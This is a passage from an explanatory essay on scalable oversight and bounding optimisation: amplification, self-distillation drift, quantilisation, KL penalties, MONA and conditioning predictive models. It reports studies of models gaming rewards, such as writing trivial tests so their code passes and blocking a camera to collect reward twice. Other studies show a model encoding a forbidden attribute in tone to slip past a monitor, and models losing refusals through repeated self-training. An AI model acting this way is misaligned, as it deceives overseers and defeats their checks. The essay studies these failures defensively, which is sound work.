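The first concerns what such an agent would believe. The agent exists only because it helps predict human behaviour, and to do that it needs to understand only its effects on the current calculation. It has never seen its choices affect anything outside the network. It would have to make extra assumptions, unsupported by its experience, to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, will survive the next update, and could later influence the world.

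The other objection is that the agent couldn't protect its weights. Some other part of the network must already be working out what a human would do, and during training the agent's only job is to approve that part's output. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a job a rock could do. Training would tend to replace the agent with something that always approves, or to reuse its weights for a task that improves accuracy. They admit this argument is less certain because it depends on the network's design. The agent and the imitator might share weights, although Cohen and Hutter expect the same pressure in that case.

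They answer two of the other arguments more briefly. A model that can simulate a person making plans has some planning ability, but working out a plan as part of a prediction is not the same as carrying it out. A model that continues a story about an AI taking over the world is imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world.

These are good reasons to doubt that an imitator would develop a hidden plan, but weaker reasons to trust one inside an amplification loop. Cohen and Hutter consider an advanced imitator that has learned from human actions, whereas after the first round most of the answers that *M* copies come from other models. They also assume that the imitator copies well. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about what its rare departures would be like. If the departures are unrelated slips, most will be harmless and a check may catch the rest. But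 if a large system combines or selects them, they could do far more damage than any single slip would suggest.

### Does repeated self-training make models drift?

Two groups tested in 2026 what happens when models repeatedly learn from their own outputs, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) began with 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, which refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests used in the study. The teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher's prompt included a short, harmless cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to give the teacher's answers without the cue, then became the next teacher.

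On a separate benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, training on text written by the teacher, with "Excellent" as the cue, raised Phi-4's compliance from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. With the same cue, training on text written by the student had a smaller effect, raising compliance to between 47% and 57%. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models less safe. The harmless cues had not made the original models more compliant, so testing the first teacher would not have revealed this effect.

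Other versions of the experiment also went wrong. When a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals, compliance rose to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, but some harmless requests selected by the researchers did. Larger models were affected more, and compliance rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words, and that each round adds to the change. Those words often determine whether a model refuses. The reported scores come from the checkpoints that did worst on a separate set of validation questions, after the researchers excluded models that produced too much nonsense. The scores are therefore close to peak misalignment, and a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point might see less.

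Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven unusual traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. ("Idempotent" means that doing something again changes nothing.) They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later.

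In ordinary supervised training, traits usually faded or stayed the same, in one case for 20 rounds. When the models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, and small changes could remove the effect. One model grew more superstitious after starting from 24 examples, but the trait almost disappeared when the researchers used 26. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same starting model with different random seeds, the trait was never amplified. In a similar test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, amplification recurred in five of ten repeats. Amplification also tended to ruin the model's writing, and the most superstitious model eventually answered mostly in emojis.

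Roe and colleagues did find reliable amplification in one setting, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits grew stronger while the text stayed mostly readable, but the effect mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights instead of continuing from the latest ones.

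| | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Roe and colleagues, supervised training | Roe and colleagues, continual preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the student learns** | To answer as it would with a cue | To repeat its predecessor's answers | To prefer the latest model's answers to the original's |
| **Starting weights each round** | Latest | Original | Latest |
| **Usual result** | Refusals break down | Trait persists or fades | Trait grows |

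In both experiments with reliable drift, something pushes the model in the same direction in every round, and the changes stay in its weights. Plain copying has no such push and loses a little of the trait each time. This explanation fits both papers, but only the restart comparison tests part of it directly. The behaviours also differ, since refusals may depend on a few opening words in a way that a whole personality doesn't.

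Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took 108 models with deliberately added faults and applied seven methods for making a model agree with itself. Reward hacking and broad misalignment usually became weaker, but sycophancy usually became stronger. Africa and Mani suggest that self-training removes behaviour that varies between samples or prompts and reinforces behaviour that stays the same. If so, it could also remove good behaviour that is fragile, such as a refusal that varies with the prompt.

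Self-training can also improve a model when it shifts the model's behaviour in the right direction. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model read a specification of how it should behave, then invented its own training tasks and graded its own answers. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour in a set of agent tests fell from 79.1% to 9.8%.

Amplification is designed to change the model in every round, because the assisted human is supposed to answer better than *M* does alone. A developer can't prevent this change without losing the improvement, but can check what else is changing.

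### Checks between rounds

Hubinger's inspections happen each time *M* is about to become the new helper, so the overseer is at least as strong as every target that *M* has learned to copy. *M* could still match or exceed the overseer if it has found a more efficient way to do what its targets did. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Hubinger therefore wants inspections frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, before *M* learns to hide it.

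He also suggests verifying something easier to check than the absence of deception. One candidate is *myopia*, which here means that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and ignores the output's consequences. A myopic model would have no reason to deceive anyone for a later reward, or to give simpler help to make the human more predictable.

If *M* is too opaque to inspect, it may never pass. Hubinger's alternative is to train on the result of the inspection:

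$$\min_M \; L_{\text{copy}}(M) + \lambda \, \Pr(\text{catastrophe} \mid M)$$

Here *L*₍copy₎ is the copying loss, the assisted overseer estimates the probability of catastrophe, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. Training on the estimate could prevent deception instead of finding it afterwards, but the model might learn to fool the overseer, as in approval training. A developer who uses this method should keep a separate test out of training.

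Drift can be measured more simply. *SAHOO* (2026) combines four comparisons between a model's new and old outputs, covering meaning, vocabulary, format, and the overall distribution of answers. An average over whole answers could miss the drift that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. A change of 3 nats in the first few words of a 300-token answer averages only 0.01 nats per token, so the opening words need to be measured separately.

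The tests should also include agentic tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after it learned to cheat in coding environments. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

Tiapkin and colleagues describe a warning sign of teacher hacking that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. They plotted the student's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales. With fresh data, the distance fell in a straight line. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

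The number of test questions also matters. If *M* answers 300 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 64 lookups all succeed only 53% of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each lookup must fail less than once in about 1,250 attempts, and *M* would have to answer around 3,750 questions without a mistake to show this.

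The restart result suggests a way to limit drift as well as detect it. After each round, the developer can train a fresh copy of the original model on the newest answers. This takes more computation and may lose some of the improvement. In the recursive self-distillation experiment from the second section, much of the gain depended on updating the teacher, and it is unclear how much would remain if every round began from the original weights.

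## How to bound a system trained on reward

The exploits in the earlier examples took over because nothing limited how far training could move the model from its starting point. A developer can add a limit by starting from a *base policy*, a model that has already learned to copy the assisted overseer, and restricting how far selection for high scores can move the model away from it. The result ranges from close to plain imitation under a very tight limit to close to free optimisation under a very loose one.

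To compare the usual limits, suppose that the base policy writes an exploit in one memo out of a million, and that the reward model scores the exploit 5 points above everything else. (These numbers are invented too.)

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* while at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a short account of it. Instead of submitting the highest-scoring answer, the system picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of what the base policy would produce. (Here *q* is a fraction, not a question as before.) With *q* = 0.01, a developer could draw 1,000 memos, rank them by score, and submit one of the best ten at random. If π₀(*y*) is the base policy's probability of answer *y*, the quantiliser's probability is

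$$Q_q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The quantiliser makes no answer more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. The exploit's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and it would rise by the same amount even if the exploit scored 5 million points above everything else, because only the ranking counts. Likewise, the quantiliser's answers do at most 1/*q* times as much harm on average as the base policy's.

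A suitable *q* is the base policy's rate of bad answers divided by the highest rate you would accept. If the base rate is one in a million and you would accept one in 10,000, *q* is 0.01. The misleading memo from the first section had a base rate of one in 1,000, so with the same *q* the system would produce it 10% of the time.

The base rate of exploits is hard to know. If it is 1%, setting *q* = 0.01 guarantees nothing. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million answers without an exploit, all checked by someone who can recognise one.

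Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds by splitting what the designer wants into the part that the score measures and the part that it leaves out. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee if the missing part can do unlimited damage but only limited good, and if the base policy handles it adequately on average. If the missing part could instead be a large benefit, so that the score underrates some answers, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee.

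Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better on the true objective than the reward-trained agent in all three tasks. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

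MIRI warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilises each of 20 steps separately with *q* = 0.5, some sequence of steps can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely. These increases also multiply across rounds of amplification if each round uses the previous round's model as its base policy. To cap the total increase at a factor of 100 over four rounds with the same *q*, that *q* must be at least about 0.32. Keeping the first base policy throughout avoids the multiplication, but then later rounds can't build much on earlier ones.

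### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-*n* is simpler still. The system draws *n* answers from the base policy and submits the one with the highest score. An exploit that beats everything else gets through whenever it turns up in the sample, so its probability is

$$1 - (1 - \pi_0)^n \;\le\; n\,\pi_0$$

With *n* = 100, this again comes to one in 10,000. Best-of-*n* therefore has the same cap as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*n*, and a developer can choose *n* in the same way as *q*.

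Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-*n* by its KL divergence from the base policy, which they took to be ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 nats for *n* = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Even if the system always picks the better one, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is accurate when each output is rare enough that the sample is unlikely to contain duplicates, which is usually true of long memos.

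When the same reward scores both, the best of *n* answers beats a single draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises that limit from 99.0% to 99.9% but makes the cap on the exploit ten times looser. There is little reason to use a very large *n* if the aim is to win comparisons.

### A penalty on KL divergence

Drawing 100 answers for every question is expensive once a model is in use. Most developers instead train the model by reinforcement learning and subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

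$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues also use:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The exponentiated update from the section on scoring reaches exactly this policy after *t* steps of size η, with β = 1/(η*t*), so stopping early is equivalent to adding a penalty in that simple model.

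The size of the score now matters a great deal. The exploit's 5-point advantage multiplies its odds by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, when β = 0.5, and by *e*²⁰, about 485 million, when β = 0.25.

| Limit | Probability of the exploit | KL from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Quantilisation, *q* = 0.01 | 0.01% | At most 4.6 |
| Best of 100 | 0.01% | At most 3.6 |
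| KL penalty, β = 1.09 | 0.01% | 0.0004 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.4 | 21% | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

As β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the system goes from mostly working to almost always cheating. It is equally likely to work or cheat at β = 5/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.36. A developer who lowers β gradually, because each reduction so far has raised the average score, gets little warning of this change.

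To keep an exploit that has an advantage of Δ points below a probability *p*, when *p* is small, the developer needs roughly

$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{\ln(p/\pi_0)}$$

For a limit of one in 10,000, this gives 5/ln 100, or about 1.09. But nobody knows Δ for an undiscovered exploit. One way around this is to clip the scores to a fixed range *R* before training. Training can then multiply an answer's probability by at most *e*^(*R*/β), which is the same kind of cap that quantilisation has.

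The safe setting also limits real improvement, though. Suppose that one base memo in ten is really better than the rest and scores 1 point more, while the exploit still scores 5 points more than an ordinary memo. With β = 1.09, the penalised model writes the better kind of memo only about 22% of the time. Best-of-100 submits a memo of that kind more than 99.9% of the time, with the same cap on the exploit. Ranking is much better than a penalty for this purpose, but it rarely finds very rare answers. If the best memo is itself one in a million, best-of-100 finds it once in 10,000 attempts, because the cap applies equally to brilliant answers and exploits.

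### What the average divergence leaves out

In the table, KL divergence from the base policy is a poor predictor of how often a model writes the exploit. With β = 0.5, the model is only 0.19 nats from the base policy, while a quantiliser can be up to 4.6 nats away, yet the model writes the exploit about 200 times as often.

KL divergence is an average over the new model's answers. If the exploit's probability rises from π₀ to *p*, it contributes *p* ln(*p*/π₀) to the total. The logarithm turns a 10,000-fold increase into a factor of about 9, and multiplying by a small *p* shrinks it further. Raising the exploit's probability from one in a million to 1% produces a total KL divergence of 0.08 nats, or less than 0.0003 nats per token in a 300-token memo.

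In the worst case, a model that stays within 3.6 nats of divergence, as best-of-100 does, could write the exploit 31% of the time. Best-of-100 writes it 0.01% of the time because of how its divergence is spread across possible answers, which the total doesn't measure. A developer who reports a KL figure as evidence of safety should therefore also measure how much more likely particular bad answers have become.

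### When the base policy is only a copy

So far we have taken the base policy's rate of exploits as given. But the base policy is a learned imitation of a trusted person, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a model close to an imitation does not keep it close to the person.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't add up the way distances do. Suppose the person never deletes the backups, but the imitator would do so once in 1,000 times. The imitator still scores very well on the copying objective. A new model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the model sometimes does something the person never does.

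The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. One such hypothesis is that people behave as they did in the training data until some event happens for the first time, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Until that event, this hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people will keep behaving as they did. It gets less weight only because it needs extra code to describe the event and the reward. A careful imitator therefore keeps a little probability on it.

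The reward-trained model can then wait for something new to happen and switch to maximising reward. The switch adds a fixed amount of divergence, roughly the length of that extra code, however trustworthy the person was. More training data barely helps because, although it uses up the simplest novel events, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

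The researchers looked for the same effect in a real model. An agent built on the open model Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens, and another copy of Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent was rewarded for how positive those replies sounded. Ordinary KL penalties were hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty. The researchers therefore built a fixed KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the agent.

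The agent learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for many more of them. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit more in. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

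Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one real teaching conversation in 22,000 looks like this, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. With the same total budget, and so less divergence per token, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in short conversations, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence.

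The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the base model couldn't rule out, but the theorem also needs reward-maximising behaviour in general to be simple, which the researchers say they didn't verify. Still, the argument is especially worrying for amplification, because a person with ever better helpers keeps producing situations that are new to the copy.

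To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, based on earlier theory about imitators that ask for help. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking the person for help. If the true description of the person is in the set, a system that stays within any KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the person. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small group of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

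### How much optimisation a reward model can support

Even without a dramatic exploit, optimising harder against a learned score eventually stops helping. Researchers measure this with a large "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's verdicts, optimise a policy against the smaller model, and score the results with the gold model. The gold score typically rises at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then levels off or falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this rise and decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-*n*. Collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

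Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the right amount of optimisation depends on the amount of human feedback. If the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons and the policy may move *K* nats from its base, the true improvement is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where σ is how much the true quality of the base policy's answers varies, and ρ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The useful setting is therefore *K* ≈ ln(ρ*M*). A smaller *K* wastes feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimising the reward model.

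In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on its judgments. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For example, if one answer in 1,000 is relevant to a given question, 300,000 comparisons support about 5.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would support 8.0 nats, which raises the attainable improvement by only about 18%.

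This advice helps get the best average result, but it doesn't protect against rare exploits. In the running example, 5.7 nats is enough for a model to write the exploit 46% of the time. The mathematical model draws the true quality of answers from a bell curve, so it barely accounts for answers that are both extremely rare and extremely bad.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

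For one pair of 4-billion-parameter models, the researchers tracked the writer's Elo rating, a scale based on head-to-head comparisons by the gold model.

| Judge used in training | Peak rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, verdict only | 961 | Not given |
| Trained, reasons first | 803 | 501 |
| Untrained, reasons first | Lower than 803 | 542 |

By the end of training, the writer with the trained reasoning judge was worse than the one whose judge had received no training for the task. Intermediate versions of the reasoning judge also sometimes produced better writers than the final, more accurate version. The training included a penalty for diverging from the starting model, with a β of 0.02, but this didn't prevent the decline.

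The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold model is a language model too, and it agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of the original story pairs. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different model as judge, the result was inconclusive. Even so, anyone choosing an overseer for reward training should test it by training a small policy against it and having people check the answers throughout. A fixed test set measures accuracy only on the kinds of answers it contains.

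### Limiting how far ahead training looks

All of these limits treat an answer as one unit. A system that acts over many steps can also cheat by combining steps that look harmless separately. Suppose *M* first writes the checklist for judging transit plans and then writes a plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the checklist with the plan's success, so it rewards *M* for leaving out criteria that are hard to meet, such as maintenance costs.

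Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a way to remove this incentive at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training for step *i* changes as follows:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \max \;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA:}\quad \max \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The ordinary objective adds up the rewards from this step and every later one. In MONA, *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. In the transit case, the overseer would score the checklist on whether it seems likely to lead to a good plan.

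Lyu and colleagues followed a similar rule when they refused to reward a model's rubrics for the success of its main task.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, giving ordinary training the same rewards each time.

In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

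In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about that. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged a summary. The hiding didn't depend on the monitor, because the agent behaved the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

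The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. The agent did the intended task with a horizon of one step, but increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew.

A developer has to choose the size of a step and the number of steps that training looks ahead, called the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and much too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. Looking a few steps further ahead helps when the overseer's estimates are noisy, but it also makes cheating more likely. In versions of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, training with a longer horizon was still safe. But a real developer won't know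 how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so they have to choose a conservative horizon.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its success as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and decisions again depended on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues also list ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe.

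| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent can still mislead the overseer with a single step |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate | It may predict a high reward without mentioning that the reward comes from cheating |
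| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Almost any exploit that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the result counts | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third row matters for amplification because an overseer who asks copies of *M* for forecasts is consulting a stronger predictor. If a copy predicts that a checklist will lead to a high-scoring plan, the overseer still has to ask why.

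MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. The memo that leaves out maintenance costs is one of these, so the overseer would still need better help or one of the earlier limits. MONA also makes the agent less capable, since the agent won't learn a brilliant strategy if no overseer can see its point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. In early 2025 they proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose cheating people might not detect, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

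The MONA paper also criticises the other limits in this section. It argues that a KL penalty measures how different a model is from its base, which doesn't directly measure how dangerous its actions are or how hard they are to supervise. It also argues that the right strength for a penalty, or the right *q* for a quantiliser, is hard to find if nobody can tell when the system is cheating. That is fair, but MONA's horizon is hard to choose for the same reason.

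In the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, sometimes with noise added, and a real overseer has no such policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.

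| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings just once. Heath's classifiers also learned from examples of cheating, which requires someone who can already recognise it. MONA was meant to work without that requirement. An agent that fails at the task nearly nine times in ten has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row means little until someone trains an agent on learned approval for long enough to become competent.

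## Why a simulated agent may be easier to constrain than a trained one

The limits in the previous section act during training or on finished answers. A developer can also try to limit a model through its prompt, by showing it examples of the kind of work they want. Pfau claims in a comment that this works better on a simulated agent than on a trained one.

### What a demonstration does

A predictor has to infer what kind of source a text came from to continue it well. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as a probability distribution over statements, so each statement in a prompt is evidence about which persona is speaking.

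In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) call the use of such evidence *conditioning*. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and let it write the rest. It wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction that announced a full solution but did not provide one. The added detail changed which document the model was predicting without adding to its knowledge of alignment. A prompt can specify what a text looks like, but the model has to infer how the text was produced.

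Write *x* for the prompt, *d* for a possible demonstrator and *y* for the next piece of work. In idealised form, the two kinds of model choose *y* like this:

$$\text{predictor:}\quad P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid d)$$

$$\text{trained agent:}\quad y^* = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{E}\left[S(x, y)\right]$$

The argument then takes three steps:

1. Demonstrations of restrained work raise *P*(*d* | *x*) for restrained demonstrators.
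2. The predictor therefore does restrained work more often, even if nobody trained it to obey demonstrations.
3. The trained agent has learned what scores well. Demonstrations change its choice only if training made the score depend on heeding them.

This also applies to specification gaming. A prompt that shows someone passing up an easy way to cheat gives a predictor evidence that the next piece of work won't cheat either. The same prompt doesn't give an agent that earned reward by cheating a reason to stop.

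A simulated agent may be easier to constrain partly because the predictor isn't working towards its character's goal. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero in a story. The model puts enemies in the hero's way because stories usually have them, even though this is bad for the hero. The hero's determination to win is part of the prediction, so it can change when the evidence the model predicts from changes.

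### Local and global code edits

Pfau's example is a developer who wants a program to run faster. The developer knows that local edits, which use only nearby information, are safe. Global edits, which aim for speed across the whole program, may break safety properties. For instance, a local edit might replace a slow sorting routine, while a global edit might check permissions only at login instead of on every request, so someone who loses permission keeps access until they next log in.

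Suppose the predictor considers only two demonstrators, at even odds. The careful one always edits locally. The fast one makes whichever edit saves the most time, and this happens to be a local edit a fraction *f* of the time. After *n* local demonstrations,

$$\frac{P(\text{fast} \mid x)}{P(\text{careful} \mid x)} = f^{\,n}$$

| How often the fast demonstrator edits locally | Local demonstrations | Probability of the fast demonstrator |
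|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5 | 44% |
| 95% | 10 | 37% |
| 95% | 68 | 3% |

Five demonstrations are enough in the first row because the fast demonstrator would probably have made a global edit by then. In the fourth row, either person would have produced almost the same ten demonstrations, so they are little help in telling whose work the model is continuing.

A quick test might not reveal the difference. On ordinary tasks, the predictor in the first row makes a global edit about 1.5% of the time (half of 3%), and the one in the fourth row about 1.9% of the time (5% of 37%). But on a task where a global edit saves a lot of time, the fast demonstrator would certainly make it, so the two rates become 3% and 37%.

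The demonstrations therefore have to come from tasks where the two people would behave differently. If the fast demonstrator would edit locally on only 10% of such tasks, two demonstrations of local edits reduce the fast demonstrator's probability to 1%. Developers should choose examples where someone passed up a tempting shortcut, and can add an instruction explaining why.

The starting odds matter too. If most programmers in the training data favored speed, so that the odds began at 99 to 1 for the fast demonstrator, the probability of the fast demonstrator would still be 76% after five demonstrations from the first row.

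Real models also don't follow this arithmetic exactly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same odds calculation but corrects for each extra example counting for less than the one before. If *n* examples counted as *n*^0.7, say, five demonstrations would be worth about three, and the fast demonstrator would keep a probability of 11% instead of 3%. Researchers often describe learning from a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference, but *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that some disagree. It also cites findings that a model's internal state can track the evidence while its behaviour remains brittle. The calculation is best used for choosing demonstrations and is a poor guide to the exact failure rate.

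### Bad examples are evidence too

A model that responds to good examples will also respond to bad ones, which can make a simulated agent less safe than a trained one. In an example that Hubinger credits to Pfau and Ethan Perez, a prompt contains many cases of the model behaving badly. A trained agent whose goal is to behave well should ignore them, while a predictor should infer that it is continuing a bad agent's behavior and behave badly again.

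One bad example can outweigh several good ones. Suppose the careful demonstrator makes a global edit by mistake 1% of the time, while the fast one makes global edits 50% of the time. After five local edits, the probability that the demonstrator is the fast one is about 3%. A single global edit then raises it to 62%, because the fast demonstrator is 50 times likelier to make that edit. It takes six more local edits to bring the probability back to about 3%.

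The developer writes only part of the prompt. A coding model also reads the program it is editing, which may be full of global edits by earlier programmers. Its own edits are added to the prompt as it works, so one slip makes the next more likely. Starting each edit with a fresh prompt and the original demonstrations would prevent slips from building up, but the model would lose track of its earlier work.

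### Predicting a harmful agent

A predictor can simulate a dangerous character as readily as a careful one. Bereska and Gavves cite the *prediction orthogonality hypothesis*, the idea that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill.

A model may simulate a dangerous character even if nobody asks for one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, as AI systems improve, a request for outstanding work becomes evidence that an AI produced it. When GPT-3.5 wrote an article for them about the future of AI, it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer".

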